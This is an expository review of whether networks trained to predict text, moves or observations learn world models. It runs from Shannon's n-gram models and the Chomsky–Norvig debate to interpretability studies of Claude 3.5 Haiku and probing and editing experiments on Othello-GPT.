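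They offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability. The agent gets 100 tries and must first press a red button or a blue one. Red commits it to the goal that the door will open at most *k* times, and blue to the goal that it will open more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses blue for low values of *k* and switches to red at 30, the probability must be about 0.3. With 100 tries, this estimate is within about one percentage point of the true probability, and more tries make it more accurate.

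The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, carry the same information as a list of probabilities, though the agent need not contain an explicit list. Richens and his colleagues also proved that the method fails for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, because such an agent can choose the best action every time without its choices revealing the probabilities.

### Does learning to predict help agents act?

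These theorems show that an agent that already acts well has a model. Many engineers hope for the reverse, that teaching an agent to predict will make it act better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In the usual training method, the model predicts what it will observe after an action and gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the actual observation.

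The researchers compared this with two deliberately useless versions. One rewarded the model for matching an observation from some other moment. The other ignored the prediction and gave the reward at random, with even odds. The results below are for agents that could choose from a list of permitted actions.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
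|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| For matching the true outcome | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| For matching an unrelated outcome | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| At random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on unrelated outcomes made the model's predictions much worse, yet its success rate on a single attempt tripled. Correct outcomes helped a little more when the agent had only one attempt. Without the list of permitted actions, training on correct outcomes seemed to reduce success. Those agents succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for agents trained on unrelated outcomes and 14.3 per cent for those with random rewards.

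Much of the improvement seems to have come from better habits. The untrained model spent about a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, compared with only 2 or 3 per cent for the three trained versions in the table. The trained versions also compared possible actions and revised their choices more often. Researchers who compared agents only before and after training could easily have credited the whole improvement to a better model of the world.

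The results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and his colleagues, which applies to agents that are close to the best possible. The agents that Che and colleagues tested failed on most of their single attempts. Che and colleagues also scored the predictions that the model wrote out, whereas the theorem concerns what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. In one of their examples, the two differ. An agent with a hot apple to deliver looks into an open microwave, reasons that heating the apple there won't work, tries it anyway, and succeeds.

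## Predicting the next word, from Shannon to large language models

Researchers can't check a model of English against known hidden states, as they did with models of the artificial processes. People were arguing about what word prediction shows long before large language models, when the best predictors were tables of counts.

### Shannon's approximations to English

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how far an engineer can shorten a message without losing any of it. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats text as the output of a random process in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols before it. On the first page, Shannon sets meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

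Researchers now call his models n-gram models. An n-gram is a run of *n* letters or words, and the model predicts the last item of the run from the others. Its probabilities come from counting. For pairs of words,

P(next word | previous word) = count of the pair / count of the previous word.

If "frontal" occurs 200 times in a library and "attack" follows it 50 times, the model gives "attack" a probability of 1/4 after "frontal". The table of the last ten digits of the Even process worked the same way.

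Shannon used letter and word probabilities to generate samples of text. When every letter was equally likely, he got strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Matching the frequencies of three-letter runs gave near-words such as "GROCID" and "DEMONSTURES". When each word depended on the one before it, the result included "frontal attack on an English writer that the character of this point". He noticed that the samples resembled English over about twice the range that the statistics covered. Statistics on longer runs would give better samples, but the tables of probabilities soon become impossible to fill.

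In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the average log score of the best possible predictor. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits a letter. Using letter frequencies lowers the estimate to 4.03 bits, using the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 3.32, and using those of triples lowers it to about 3.1. English speakers have absorbed far more of the language's statistics than any table Shannon could compile, so he asked someone to guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right for 80 of 100 letters.

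Those counts don't fix the entropy exactly. Suppose an ideal guesser is right on the first attempt 80 per cent of the time and on the second attempt the rest of the time. If every letter is a choice between two letters with 80–20 odds, the entropy is 0.72 bits a letter. If the next letter is instead certain 60 per cent of the time and a fair coin toss otherwise, the record of guesses is the same but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the true value lies between two such extremes, and his data put English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits a letter. Computers took decades to get close to that range. In 1992 a team at IBM used a model based on three-word sequences to set an upper bound of 1.75 bits a character.

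### Colorless green ideas

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that this whole approach missed what matters about grammar. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compares two strings of words:

Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Any English speaker can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, though both are nonsense. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation. He inferred that any statistical model would have to rule out both as equally remote from English. He made the same point with "I saw a fragile ...", since a speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" after those words but knows at once that only "whale" is possible.

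His other objection concerns dependencies between words that are far apart. Chomsky had already argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that n-gram models come no closer to a grammar of English as *n* grows. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment." If the subject is "I", the verb must be "fiddle". A speaker can add any number of "evers", and once there are more of them than the model's context can hold, the model has no basis for choosing between "fiddle" and "fiddles".

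These remarks had a large effect. According to Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, they killed off interest in probabilistic methods for syntax.

The objection about distance is correct for n-gram models. The one about unseen words depends on an assumption that Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, shows to be false. A model that simply divides counts will give every unseen pair a probability of zero, but statisticians had methods for avoiding this before Chomsky wrote. Pereira used a model with 16 hidden classes of words, in which

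P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class),

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose that half the words after "green" belong to a certain class, and that "ideas" makes up one in a thousand of the words in that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0005 after "green", even if nobody has ever written the two together. The classes also save space. With 10,000 words, a full table of pairs has 100 million entries, while this model has about 320,000.

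Pereira fitted his model to newspaper text. It made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse, a difference of nearly 18 bits. The sentence is famous, so it might have been in the newspapers. To rule that out, Norvig fitted a cruder model to books published between 1800 and 1954, and still got a ratio of about 10,000.

These results refute the claim that a statistical model must treat the two strings alike, but they don't show that probability measures grammaticality. Norvig points out that both strings are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well", and a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. A fairer test compares two strings that differ in grammaticality and as little else as possible. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018) argues that the probability-based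 models of its time missed phenomena that syntactic theories capture. Today's language models can use many thousands of preceding words as context, and they routinely get verbs like Norvig's right.

### Approximating unanalysed data

Chomsky's deeper complaint was that describing language accurately does not explain it, and better models did not resolve it. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical methods. Chomsky said the field had a new notion of scientific success: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." Elsewhere, he had compared such work to collecting butterflies.

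Norvig, then at Google, replied that science has always consisted largely of accurate description. He looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than providing insight, though he admitted he might be biased. The first article he picked reports a better electrode for light-emitting displays, and Chomsky was not disputing the purpose of that kind of work.

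Norvig's examples are more persuasive. In a trillion words of English text, the rule "I before E" is right 79 per cent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent. A simple, memorable rule that seems to offer some insight into spelling can therefore be wrong, and we can find this out by counting. Norvig also mentions the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume by averaging over molecules that nobody could follow individually. The law ignores most of the mechanism but gives both good predictions and insight.

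Norvig's handshake example is the one most directly about mechanism. When *n* justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. One can calculate the number of handshakes as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or look it up in a table that runs from 0 for no justices to 36 for nine. Norvig says that the formula and the table are the same theory, since they give the same answer in every case that can arise, and that people may prefer the formula only for other reasons. One reason he gives is that Congress might add a justice. The formula would then give the answer, 45, while the table has no entry for ten justices. The sunrise formula had the same advantage over the farmer's records, and this advantage seems too important to count as a matter of taste.

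Chomsky wanted a theory of what speakers know, and a record of what they say is at best indirect evidence for such a theory. Norvig answers that listeners must constantly guess the meaning of noisy, ambiguous sentences, so a theory of what they know will probably need probabilities too. This is a good reason to use a probabilistic model, but it doesn't show that the most accurate one works the way people do. Norvig describes engineering success as evidence, but not proof, that a model is scientifically successful. Accuracy isn't proof because, as Breiman's black boxes show, different models can predict equally well.

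### The compression argument

Sutskever makes a stronger claim than Norvig. In a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in March 2023, he said that a network that learns to compress text very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called text "a projection of the world" and said that the network learns more and more about people, their motives and their situations. *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (Miessler, 2026) quotes the central passage.

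The argument has three steps:

1. A better predictor of a text provides a shorter code for it.
2. The shortest code exploits whatever process generated the text.
3. A network that predicts text well therefore represents that process.

Shannon's guessing experiment shows why prediction and coding are equivalent. In one passage of 129 letters, his guesser got 89 right. Shannon replaced those letters with dashes and kept the 40 that the guesser missed. Anyone with an identical twin of the guesser could recover the original by asking the twin to guess each letter and correcting him wherever the shortened text shows a letter. The same computer program can do the guessing at both ends. If a program, however accurate, gives the next symbol a probability *p*, a well-designed code can record that symbol in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the log score. A page of 1,000 letters takes about 4,760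 bits with a predictor that treats every symbol as equally likely, and 1,300 bits with one that averages 1.3 bits a letter.

The link between short codes and the process behind the text is less direct. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal form of prediction that favours short descriptions, and Pereira cites it as a way for a learner to prefer simple grammars. Imagine averaging the forecasts of every possible program, and giving a program *k* bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The average can never give a text less than 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that this program gives it. Taking logarithms,

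total log score of the average ≤ total log score of the program + *k*.

If a program of 1,000 bits generates the text, the average's total loss is at most 1,000 bits more than the program's, however long the text is. Over a million letters, that is at most 0.001 bits a letter. However, no computer can compute the average over every program. The bound also applies only to the probabilities, and different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, as in the version of the Even process with two alternating coins.

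People write most text, so a good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes, their lies and the conventions of their fiction. If most writers repeat a false story about a famous general, the best prediction of the next sentence about him will repeat it. To predict well, a network may need to represent both what is true and what people say, but representing the truth improves its log score only where it helps predict what people say.

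A trained network is not the shortest code, so it might not describe the world even if the shortest code did. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model with 70 billion weights to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The compressed text took up 8.3 per cent of its original size, but the weights needed to decode it took up about 140 times the original size. The weights were small compared with the model's training data, which ran to several trillion letters, so the network could not have stored all of the data word for word. It still had room for a few hundred thousand books' worth of memorised detail. A network that large does not have to find an elegant description if a patchwork of special cases predicts the text well enough.

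### The detective novel

In the same conversation, Sutskever gave the example of a reader who has followed a long detective novel full of characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the murderer is ..., and the reader has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that someone who predicts that word well must have understood the plot.

Solving the crime barely improves a predictor's average score. If there are six suspects and the predictor has no idea which is guilty, the murderer's name adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to its score. If it has solved the crime, the name adds almost nothing. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 words, the difference is 0.000026 bits a word. A network's average score could therefore be extremely close to the best possible even if it had never identified a murderer. The lookup table for the Even process came close to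 a perfect score in the same way.

The example still has some value. Training adjusts the weights after every batch of text, and similar small improvements in prediction recur across millions of stories, arguments and instructions, so they can still shape the network. But the evidence would have to come from the last word, and a model could name the murderer correctly for other reasons. The murderer in such books is often the person who seemed least likely, and reviews reveal the endings of famous novels. Miessler suggests testing models on a new murder mystery. An even better test would use two versions that differ only in a single clue that changes who is guilty, and check whether the model's prediction changes too.

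### The octopus

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at finding patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

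The octopus succeeds at small talk. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build it and doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus's reply would show that it doesn't understand. They define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language, and the octopus has only had access to the words.

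Part of this argument was a prediction about behaviour that no longer holds. When Bender and Koller gave the question about the bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, the replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears and can discuss the design of a catapult at length. Their training data include many descriptions of bears, sticks and levers, which gives them an advantage over the octopus, which had only the conversation of two people. Many are also trained on images, so their knowledge does not all come from text.

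The rest of the argument concerns what it takes for a word to mean something. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts, which a network could learn from text. Similarly, someone given only the distances between a country's towns can draw an accurate map of them, but can't tell which side is north, whether the map is a mirror image, or which actual town each dot represents. Text could teach a network how concepts relate without connecting the words to things. Predicting what happens to a coconut on a catapult depends mostly on these relations, so the octopus could answer questions that Bender and Koller expected it to fail, even if they are right about meaning.

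### Training beyond prediction

Current models, however, owe their success partly to training that goes beyond prediction. After training a model to predict text, companies usually train it further on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checkers score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is no longer trained to match how often people would write each token. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to exam questions matched its accuracy closely before this later training and much less closely after it.

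Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at Apple described such reasoning as an "illusion of thinking" that collapsed on surprisingly simple problems. Similar models then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to defend a general claim that the models can't reason. They show little about what prediction alone can teach, because the training also rewarded correct answers.

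The training objective is a poor guide to what happens inside a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens need not work by looking up which token usually comes next. This is a good reply to people who call language models "just" next-token predictors. It is an equally good objection to Sutskever's argument, because if the objective doesn't determine the mechanism, we can't infer a world model from the objective.

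### What researchers have found inside

If "world model" is defined broadly enough, a language model can qualify without anyone examining its internals. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, proves that every language model is a special case of a world model by treating the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as an action. Shannon's table of word pairs would also qualify under this definition. Dubois also cites more useful evidence from inside models.

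In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT gave Llama-2, an open model from Meta, the names of many thousands of places and recorded its activity. Linear probes recovered latitude and longitude from this activity with an R² of about 0.9 for places around the world. Other probes recovered dates, such as the years historical figures died. They studied versions trained only on next-token prediction, so the result concerns what prediction can teach.

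These experiments mainly showed that places and dates could be decoded. The researchers supplied the true coordinates when they fitted the probes. Simpler methods can also recover some geography from text. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan could estimate the positions of American cities from the contexts in which newspapers mentioned them, because writers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. Even a perfect map would be only part of a world model, because it leaves out how the world changes.

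Researchers at Anthropic published stronger evidence in March 2025. They built a more readable network that imitated the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They used it to trace how features, which are patterns of activity that respond to recognisable ideas, influenced one another. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

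The model therefore used a representation of Texas, which the question never named. A system that had memorised only the pairing of Dallas with Austin would have had no such representation to replace. The model also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of what produced the answer.

They also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it ended the line with "green", which does not rhyme. The model used the planned word to compose the line, since changing that word changed the whole line. This resembles the RRXOR experiment, in which training on the next bit preserved information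 about later ones. But this state is a plan for the text, and it shows nothing about how well the model represents events outside the text.

Anthropic's method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what they found may not come from learning to predict the next word.

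A later Anthropic study, which Astral Codex Ten describes, examined how a model predicts line breaks in text with lines of fixed width, a task closer to pure prediction. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions. It compares this count with the line width by rotating one such curve against another. Interventions on the count changed the model's predictions in the expected way, so the model used it. The network also updates the count at each word by adding the word's length. This state fits the definition of a world model better than the map does, although it covers only the width of a page.

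### Whether a world model is enough

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a language model with representations like these for everything it wrote about might still fall short of human understanding, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand. Besides the computer made of dominoes, they use two examples from the philosophy of science.

The first concerns proofs. To show that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid supposed there was a complete list, multiplied all the primes on it together and added 1. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, this gives 31. Dividing by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the new number must have a prime factor that the list left out. Gupta and Pruthi treat each line of the proof as a state. A system that tracks these states can confirm that every line follows from earlier ones. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want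 to know why the steps come in that order before they say they understand. Someone who understands the proof should also be able to pick out the key idea and say why it was natural to try.

This is a fair description of the difference between checking a proof and understanding it, but the world model in the example seems too limited, because it represents the lines of the proof and not the numbers they describe. A system with a working model of numbers could predict what happens if Euclid adds 2 instead of 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the result is 32, which is divisible by 2, so the proof fails. Being able to predict this is a good part of knowing why Euclid adds 1. It would not explain how anyone thought of multiplying the primes together, so it only partly meets Poincaré's demand.

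Gupta and Pruthi worry that more abstract states would make the idea harder to refute. This worry applies more to states that someone adds after the fact to rescue the theory than to a state that researchers name in advance and then change. "The state containing Dallas" is fairly abstract, but if the answer had stayed Austin when researchers replaced Texas with California, the experiment would have counted against it.

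Their other example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to a lower one. In hydrogen, the energy of orbit *n* is −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second therefore releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, the energy of a photon of red light. Someone could simulate all this without knowing why Bohr restricted the orbits. He wanted to explain why heated gases give off light only at certain wavelengths, which earlier physics could not do. The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody understands the theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve.

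Popper's requirement is reasonable for understanding Bohr's theory, but understanding the theory is different from understanding hydrogen. Bohr's orbits predicted the wavelengths of hydrogen's light very accurately, yet physicists gave them up in the 1920s because electrons don't travel around the nucleus on fixed tracks. A historian may therefore know exactly what problem Bohr faced and still have the wrong picture of the atom. A student may get the right picture from modern quantum mechanics without ever hearing of that problem.

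## Othello: a board found inside a network trained on move lists

Unlike ordinary text, a board game has a known state that researchers can check a network against. The record of a game is a kind of text, with moves in place of words. A short program can work out from it exactly what was on the board after each move.

### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs is trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own, and then flips the trapped discs. A player who can't do this misses a turn.

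Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. Black's move is written in the record only as "C5", with no colours, captures or board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the list of moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games by strong human players.

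On held-out games, the network trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.17 per cent for the network trained on human games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top predicted move was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time in games it could not have seen. This rules out memorised games as the explanation, but its training games probably reached many of the same positions through different move orders. For example, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board.

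### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer. Small neural networks used as probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the best layer.

A probe that is itself a neural network might work out the board from traces of the moves instead of reading it from Othello-GPT. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network, which also carries traces of the moves. The error rate never fell below 25 per cent, so the probe evidently couldn't work out the full board by itself, though the trained network might still have kept the moves in a form that made the board easier to work out.

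The editing experiment is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation, adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then let the network finish its prediction. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers used unedited information and partly undid the change.

In the example above, suppose an edit turns D5 back to white after Black has played C5. White could then play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. No real game can reach this position, because Black's move must capture the disc on D5. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced reachable positions and 1,000 that produced impossible ones.

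To score each edit, the researchers took as many of the network's top choices as there were legal moves on the edited board. They counted an error for each illegal move among those choices and each legal move left out. In the example, a network that ignored the edit would make at least two errors, because it would still choose C6 and leave out a legal move. On the reachable positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both measured against the edited board. On the impossible positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

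By this report's definition, the network uses its representation of the board. The results from the impossible positions are especially convincing, because the network can't have memorized which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked with different labels. On the network trained on random games, a linear probe for black, white or empty was about 75 per cent accurate. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent. Guessing the most common content of each square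 at that stage of the game gave 61.8 per cent.

The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can read the board. Suppose one number in the network's activity is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). On Black's turn +1 means black, but on White's turn it means white. A linear probe for black has to give this number the same weight on every turn, so it will be wrong about half the time whether that weight is positive or negative. A nonlinear probe can also use whose turn it is to correct the sign.

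The network's version is also more convenient for predicting moves, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that works with "mine" and "yours" needs only one set. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seems sensible in hindsight, and they warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A poor score can mean that the information is missing or that the researcher has chosen the wrong labels, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

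The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate method did. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02 errors.

A high probe score can also mislead. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that researchers should compare every probe's score with a floor, meaning how well simple facts about the input predict the same feature. In Othello, one such fact is which squares are occupied. Garg finds that this fact alone explains the score of the linear black-or-white probe but not that of the mine-or-yours probe.

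*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the linear result philosophically significant, since a deep network could have encoded the board in a form that no simple probe could read. Linearity makes the board easier for researchers to study, but a network could use a nonlinear encoding just as well to choose legal moves. The linear result therefore seems to reveal more about the inductive bias of transformers than about whether they have a world model. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that even 64 accurate linear probes miss part of the structure of the game, because they treat each square separately and ignore the distinction between where a disc is and whose it is.

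### How the network works out the board

At each move, Othello-GPT has to work out the board again from the list of moves, doing much of the work in parallel. It can't follow the game one move at a time, turning over discs as a person would, because a game lasts up to 60 moves, the network has only eight layers, and a later layer can't pass its finished board back to an earlier one.

Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square that appears in the move list stays full for the rest of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer. Working out who owns each disc takes longer, because a disc can be flipped many times.

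In 2024, researchers examining the network's components found a neuron that applies a very local rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both full, the neuron makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, since the new disc may well have captured that line. If it captured discs along a different line, the rule is wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with many such rules rather than a single compact procedure.

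Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron's activity. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no tests in a row on the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons detect a particular pattern that makes a move legal. A move to a corner, for instance, can be legal in 18 ways, because each of the corner's three lines can hold one to six opposing discs before one of the player's own.

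Singh and colleagues tested the rules by switching off the neurons that responded to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal. It did so in 8 per cent of the positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most positions something else in the network kept the move's probability up. Other researchers have found circuits for changes of ownership that don't follow such rules.

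These findings do not by themselves seem to be evidence against a world model, though they are sometimes taken that way. A conventional Othello program also makes a long series of local checks, and a network that had to make many of them at once would look like a collection of small rules even if together they produced a correct board. The rules are evidence against a world model only where they produce an incorrect board, or where the network gets its answer without using the board.

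This does seem to happen late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. After the midpoint, fewer squares are empty than full, and each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. A simpler rule, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by one player's discs, may therefore be enough. But the network still used the board, since edits in the second half of the game reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11.

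The network is also less reliable at this stage. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. They could also tell from the network's activity whether a move was illegal because the square was full, because it captured nothing, or because it was the other player's turn. They haven't yet tested whether changing this information would change the network's moves, so it isn't known whether the network uses it.

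A world model also has to represent how the board changes. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they removed that information for one disc, the network usually predicted as if the disc had kept its old colour. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though directly editing the network's representation of the board worked better.

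### A test by retraining

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned to predict moves will rely on the board when it learns something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines what a network does after a little retraining and needs no access to its internal activity. They also tested a network trained on planetary orbits.

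For Othello, they give each board a random label of 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, on 100 lists of moves with the labels of the boards they lead to. After this they ask it to label other lists. They repeat the whole procedure with 100 different sets of labels and calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(same answer | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

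R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, by giving the same answer when two lists of moves lead to the same board. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by giving different answers for different boards. The labels are random, so two different boards should share an answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores to run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

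Neither score means much alone. A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, while one that answers at random for each list, with equal odds, gets a perfect D-IB but an R-IB of 0.

They compared networks that had already learned to predict moves (pretrained) with networks of the same design that started the labelling task with random weights:

| Design | R-IB, random start | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, random start | D-IB, pretrained |
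|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The pretrained transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet learning to predict moves made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. If the rescaling is linear, it gave the same answer for identical boards about 85 per cent of the time and for different boards about 69 per cent of the time. The correct figures are 100 and 50 per cent.

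The transformer has the least favorable results of the five designs. In the other four, which carry memory from one move to the next, pretraining raised R-IB considerably but lowered D-IB. A network with random weights can also get a high D-IB by behaving erratically, as the RNN evidently did.

It is less obvious how an untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. Vafa and colleagues built the test from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, so that a network couldn't tell boards apart just from which moves had been played. But the test also includes the shorter beginnings of those openings, which do contain different moves. The untrained transformer may have done well by using which moves were in the list and ignoring their order.

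### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks group boards by their legal next moves. This grouping is coarser than tracking the full board, since many different boards allow the same moves. Suppose the corner H8 is the only empty square left. Whether a player can move there depends only on the 21 discs in its row, column and diagonal, so boards that differ only in the colours of the other 42 discs have the same legal moves.

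To test the idea, they split D-IB in two. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four designs also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. These results fit the suggestion, but boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to have more discs in common, so a network that compared whole boards might confuse them too.

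Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network to write out the whole board. The network often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its predicted board frequently matched those on the true board. They conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves.

A perfect predictor would need more than the current legal moves, because two boards may allow the same moves now and different ones three turns later. Such boards generally belong to different causal states. Some discs, however, stop mattering for prediction. In the example with one empty corner, the 42 other discs may decide who wins, but the record of moves doesn't include the winner. A network could therefore predict these records perfectly without representing the colours of those discs at the end.

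### Why both sets of results can be true

The editing experiments tested how Othello-GPT predicts moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what similar networks learn from a hundred new labels. A network can use the board to choose moves but rely on something else when it learns a different task. Its activity also contains the order of the moves, the stage of the game and the list of legal replies, and any of these might happen to fit a hundred random labels.

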